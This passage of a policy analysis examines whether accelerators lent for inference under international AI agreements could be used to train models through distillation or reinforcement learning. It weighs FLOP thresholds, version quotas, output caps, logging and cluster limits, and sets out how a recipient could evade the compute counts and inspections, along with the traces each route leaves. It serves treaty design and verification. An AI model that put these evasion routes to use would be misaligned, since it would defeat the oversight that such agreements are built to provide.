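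Newer chips are much faster. In July 2026, CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, reached 441,740 tokens a second with R1 on 68 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators, or about 6,500 each. Results in Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* come to about 7,300 tokens a second for each GB200, 9,400 for each GB300 and 16,400 for each of the new Vera Rubin chips (a preview result). These are vendors' benchmark runs on well-tuned systems, so everyday speeds will be lower.

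Software also improves after a provider signs an agreement. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report that better software alone raised the output of Nvidia's B200 by about 1.7 times in six weeks. They put the cost of GB300 output at $0.156 per million tokens. At that price, all the text in the example's day costs about $135,000.

Some measurements are far below 1,000 tokens a second per accelerator. DeepSeek got about 240 usable tokens a second per accelerator when it generated R1's training data. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives 74 when each user receives 50 tokens a second, and most of those 74 are prompt tokens.

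Much of the variation comes from how quickly each user gets an answer. An accelerator that handles many requests together produces more text in total, but each user waits longer. In one set-up in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each accelerator's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Nobody is waiting for training text, so a recipient can generate it at low speed per request, where total output is highest. A provider that sized an allocation for customers who want fast answers could be supplying many times that capacity for generating data.

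The table shows what these speeds mean for the example. NVIDIA's benchmarks supply the last two rows.

| Tokens a second per accelerator | Basis | One day's output from 10,000 | Share that 16 H100s can train on in a day | Time for generation to use 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | DeepSeek generating R1's data | 0.2 trillion | 1.2% | 16 hours |
| 1,000 | The example | 0.9 trillion | 0.3% | 3.8 hours |
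| 7,300 | GB200 | 6.3 trillion | 0.04% | 31 minutes |
| 16,400 | Vera Rubin preview | 14 trillion | 0.02% | 14 minutes |

Generation speed barely affects the outside cluster, because in every row it has more text than it can use. Its training time depends mostly on how much of that text is worth training on. A single pass takes under two days on a set the size of DeepSeek's, 35 days on a tenth of the day's output, and 350 days on all of it. Muennighoff and colleagues' results support the low end, since their student model did about as well when trained on 1,000 chosen solutions as on all 59,000. But they were teaching it to reason at length, and nobody has shown that 1% is enough for every skill.

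### What the counting rules would register

Under MIRI's draft, a developer needs approval for a training run of 10²² FLOP or more. Training on the selected 1% takes 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a fifth of that threshold, and three passes would still be below it. Generating the text uses more than 10²² FLOP in under four hours. If the draft counted generation as the European guidelines do, including the text the recipient discarded, the student's total would be 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, 97% of it from generation.

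*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Four of them set thresholds, and only the draft by Scher and colleagues strictly limits further training of finished models. The table compares the example with these thresholds.

| Threshold | Where it applies | Selected training as a share of it | Time for generation to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
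| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues, approval needed | 19% | 3.8 hours |
| 10²³ | Scher and colleagues, ban on further training of older models | 1.9% | 1.6 days |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues, ban on training | 0.2% | 16 days |
| 10²⁵ | Ban in a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 0.02% | 5 months |
| 10²⁷ | Ban in two other proposals | 0.0002% | 43 years |

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 10²³ because nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, but an agreement can prevent "large modifications to them via post-training". The example shows that a modification can have a large effect while using few FLOP. The selected training takes a fiftieth of the limit, about as much as DeepSeek used for its 32-billion-weight student. Scher and colleagues also say that models trained at the 10²² scale have so far seemed innocuous. That is reassuring about models trained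 from scratch at that scale, but less so about a model that someone else has already pre-trained with far more FLOP.

Serving ordinary customers' requests would also take the allocation past 10²² FLOP before noon on its first day, so an inspector can't learn much from the count without knowing which tokens went into training.

### Four routes compared

The recipient could use its 16 H100s in four ways, and the allocation does a different amount of work in each.

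On-policy reinforcement learning depends on weight refreshes more than on computing power. If the five million rollouts in DeepSeek's run on a 32-billion-weight model averaged 5,000 tokens, the outside cluster could train on them once in about nine days, and a few dozen of the allocation's accelerators could generate them in that time. But the run needed more than 600 weight refreshes. With one refresh a day, the run would take 20 months, and with one a month, 50 years.

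Distilling an open-weight model takes the least time. In about seven minutes, the whole allocation could generate as many tokens as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contain, and the outside cluster could train on them within a week.

If the recipient distils a hosted model, another company's accelerators generate the text. The allocation is used for at most some filtering and tidying, so restrictions on it barely affect this route. A recipient that kept one attempt in every 100 would have to pay for all 100. At the $2.19 per million output tokens that DeepSeek charged for R1 in early 2025, the day of text in this example would cost $1.9 million. It would take 161 million requests, more than Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over three months.

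If the recipient trains on its own model's output, each round takes up to a day of generation and three and a half days of training, so the outside cluster could complete about 80 rounds a year. After each round, the recipient has to load the new version of the model onto the allocation.

| Route | Trace it leaves | Condition that would stop or slow it | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
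| On-policy reinforcement learning | New weights every few minutes or hours; outputs that the declared model does not reproduce | A small quota of new versions, with re-running of sampled outputs | Slower fixes and upgrades; less room for customised models |
| Distilling an open-weight model | Ordinary text; perhaps many attempts at the same problems | Limits on the outside cluster; a very tight cap on output | Little from the first, except for small laboratories; severe rationing from the second |
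| Distilling a hosted model | Accounts, payments and prompts that the model's owner can see | The owner's usage limits, bans and protection of hidden reasoning | Some refused requests and lost features for the owner's customers |
| Training on its own model's output | Repeated attempts at graded problems; a new version after each round | A quota of new versions; limits on the outside cluster | Longer waits between upgrades |

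### Approved weights

A quota on approved model versions does the most to separate honest use from training. A hospital that runs one model for a year needs one approved version, while DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning run needed hundreds. A quota also cuts the recipient's rounds of training on its own model from about 80 a year to the number of versions it allows.

The condition requires someone to decide which models to approve, and a provider that approves only old ones will leave its recipient's hospitals and firms behind those elsewhere. Exceptions for urgent fixes and customers' adapters would reduce the harm but give inspectors more to watch.

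A traffic limit can't replace the list because, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out, limits on traffic between groups of chips don't prevent small training runs inside a group. The selected training in the example would take 72 H100s about 19 hours, so a provider that relied on a traffic limit alone could miss training on the allocation itself.

### Caps on output

A cap on tokens is easy to understand, and an inspector can enforce it without reading anyone's conversations. Two proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include a similar limit, on processing speed. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets the higher of the two, 10²⁰ FLOP a second for a running model, and would require permission from a remote controller for tightly connected clusters above 10¹⁸. Ten thousand H100s have a combined peak of about 10¹⁹, so the 10²⁰ limit would not restrict the cluster in this example. That limit restricts how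 much thinking a very capable AI can do at once, and generating training data takes much less processing speed.

A cap on output low enough to limit the training data would make the allocation useless to its users. The example's output is about 17,000 tokens a day for each of 50 million people. If the provider cut that by 90%, each person would get about 1,700 tokens, or one or two long answers, and the accelerators would still generate enough in a day to keep the outside cluster training for 35 days. Cutting output to what the cluster's 16 H100s can train on in a day would leave each person about 50 tokens, a sentence or two.

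Caps may make more sense for particular users. A provider could let a hospital system draw heavily on the allocation and limit a research institute that asks for millions of solutions to mathematics problems. But the provider would then have to judge users by their prompts, which would reduce their privacy, and it would also limit teachers and engineers who have good reasons to ask for such solutions.

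### Logging

A complete record of inputs and outputs takes little storage. If the example's users had the same ratio of input to output tokens as DeepSeek's, the allocation would handle about 4 trillion tokens a day, or 8 terabytes. A year of records would fill about 150 hard drives of 20 terabytes each.

Logs are most useful after the event. If a suspiciously capable student model appears six months later, an inspector can search the logs for prompts that might have produced its training data, which no check on live traffic can do. The possibility of a search may also deter a recipient that expects to publish or sell its models.

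However, as with a watermark, an inspector has to find the student model first. Ordinary users would lose privacy, since the record would hold a country's medical questions, legal drafts and personal conversations for as long as inspectors could search it.

### Limits on the outside cluster

The size of the outside cluster determines how much of the generated text the recipient can use, so the limit on its size affects every route in the table. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposed extending the draft treaty to cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, to stop evaders from joining thousands of small sites into one training run. MIRI estimated that this would nearly double the cost of such a run and require five times as many sites.

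MIRI expects whistleblowers, inspections or the initial tracking of chips to expose such a network, because tens of thousands of sites need technicians. Distillation in the example needs only one site, which is legal. An inspector who found it would have no grounds to object unless the agreement treated the site as part of the allocation.

Lowering the limit would slow the recipient without stopping it. With four H100s, a pass through the selected text would take two weeks instead of three and a half days. Four H100s have only 320 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a student model of about 27 billion weights by the count above. A lower limit would also require universities and small firms to register equipment that they now buy without permission. MIRI wanted the rules lenient enough that ordinary people would never break them by accident.

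The limit is also the only one of these conditions that covers accelerators the allocation frees for other work. Suppose the recipient already owns 1,000 H100s that serve customers and moves those customers onto the allocation. Its outside cluster grows from 16 H100s to 1,016, more than sixty-fold, even though no text has left the supervised machines.

### The case for inference-only terms

The strongest argument for the terms is how much training they prevent. If the 10,000 accelerators were H100s and the recipient could train on them at 40% of peak, it could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in about ten days. The outside cluster's 16 H100s would need more than 16 years. Generating more text would not close that gap, because the outside cluster has to process every token used in training.

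The allocation also adds little to what a recipient could do without it. A set of worked solutions the size of DeepSeek's would have cost about $9,400 at R1's public price in early 2025, so refusing the allocation would not have stopped anyone from getting the text. A provider could accept this leakage and concentrate on preventing reinforcement learning with a quota on new model versions, which makes most users wait a few days. A recipient that gets no allocation may also build data centres that nobody inspects.

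This argument assumes the outside cluster is small. That is reasonable under an agreement like MIRI's, where inspectors track nearly all the world's chips. In a deal between two countries, the provider may not know how many accelerators the recipient has elsewhere.

### The case against

A recipient need not repeat V3's pre-training, because V3's weights are public, as are those of the Kimi models on which Cursor and Cognition built. Preventing pre-training therefore protects less than it seems to, because an allocation can still help with the later stages of training, which have produced most of the recent gains in reasoning and programming. If open models stay close to the frontier, a few days on a small cluster will be enough to give a recipient most of the skills of a teacher model running on the allocation.

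The price of leaked text also offers little reassurance under a strict agreement. If inspectors controlled every public service that could write such text, the provider of an inference-only allocation would become one of the few remaining sources. Price offers little reassurance about selection either, because a recipient with thousands of idle accelerators can generate 100 attempts to keep one every night, even though few buyers would pay to do so.

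Critics can add that the conditions would bring the provider political trouble and only part of the intended benefit. Every hospital and firm that uses the allocation would face quotas, logs and inspections, yet the recipient could still distill from an approved open model under every condition except a strict limit on outside clusters. A provider that can enforce that limit has already achieved most of what it needs to prevent training. Otherwise, it can only guess the size of the outside cluster, and a recipient with 5,000 hidden H100s could train on nearly nine tenths of the allocation's output every day.
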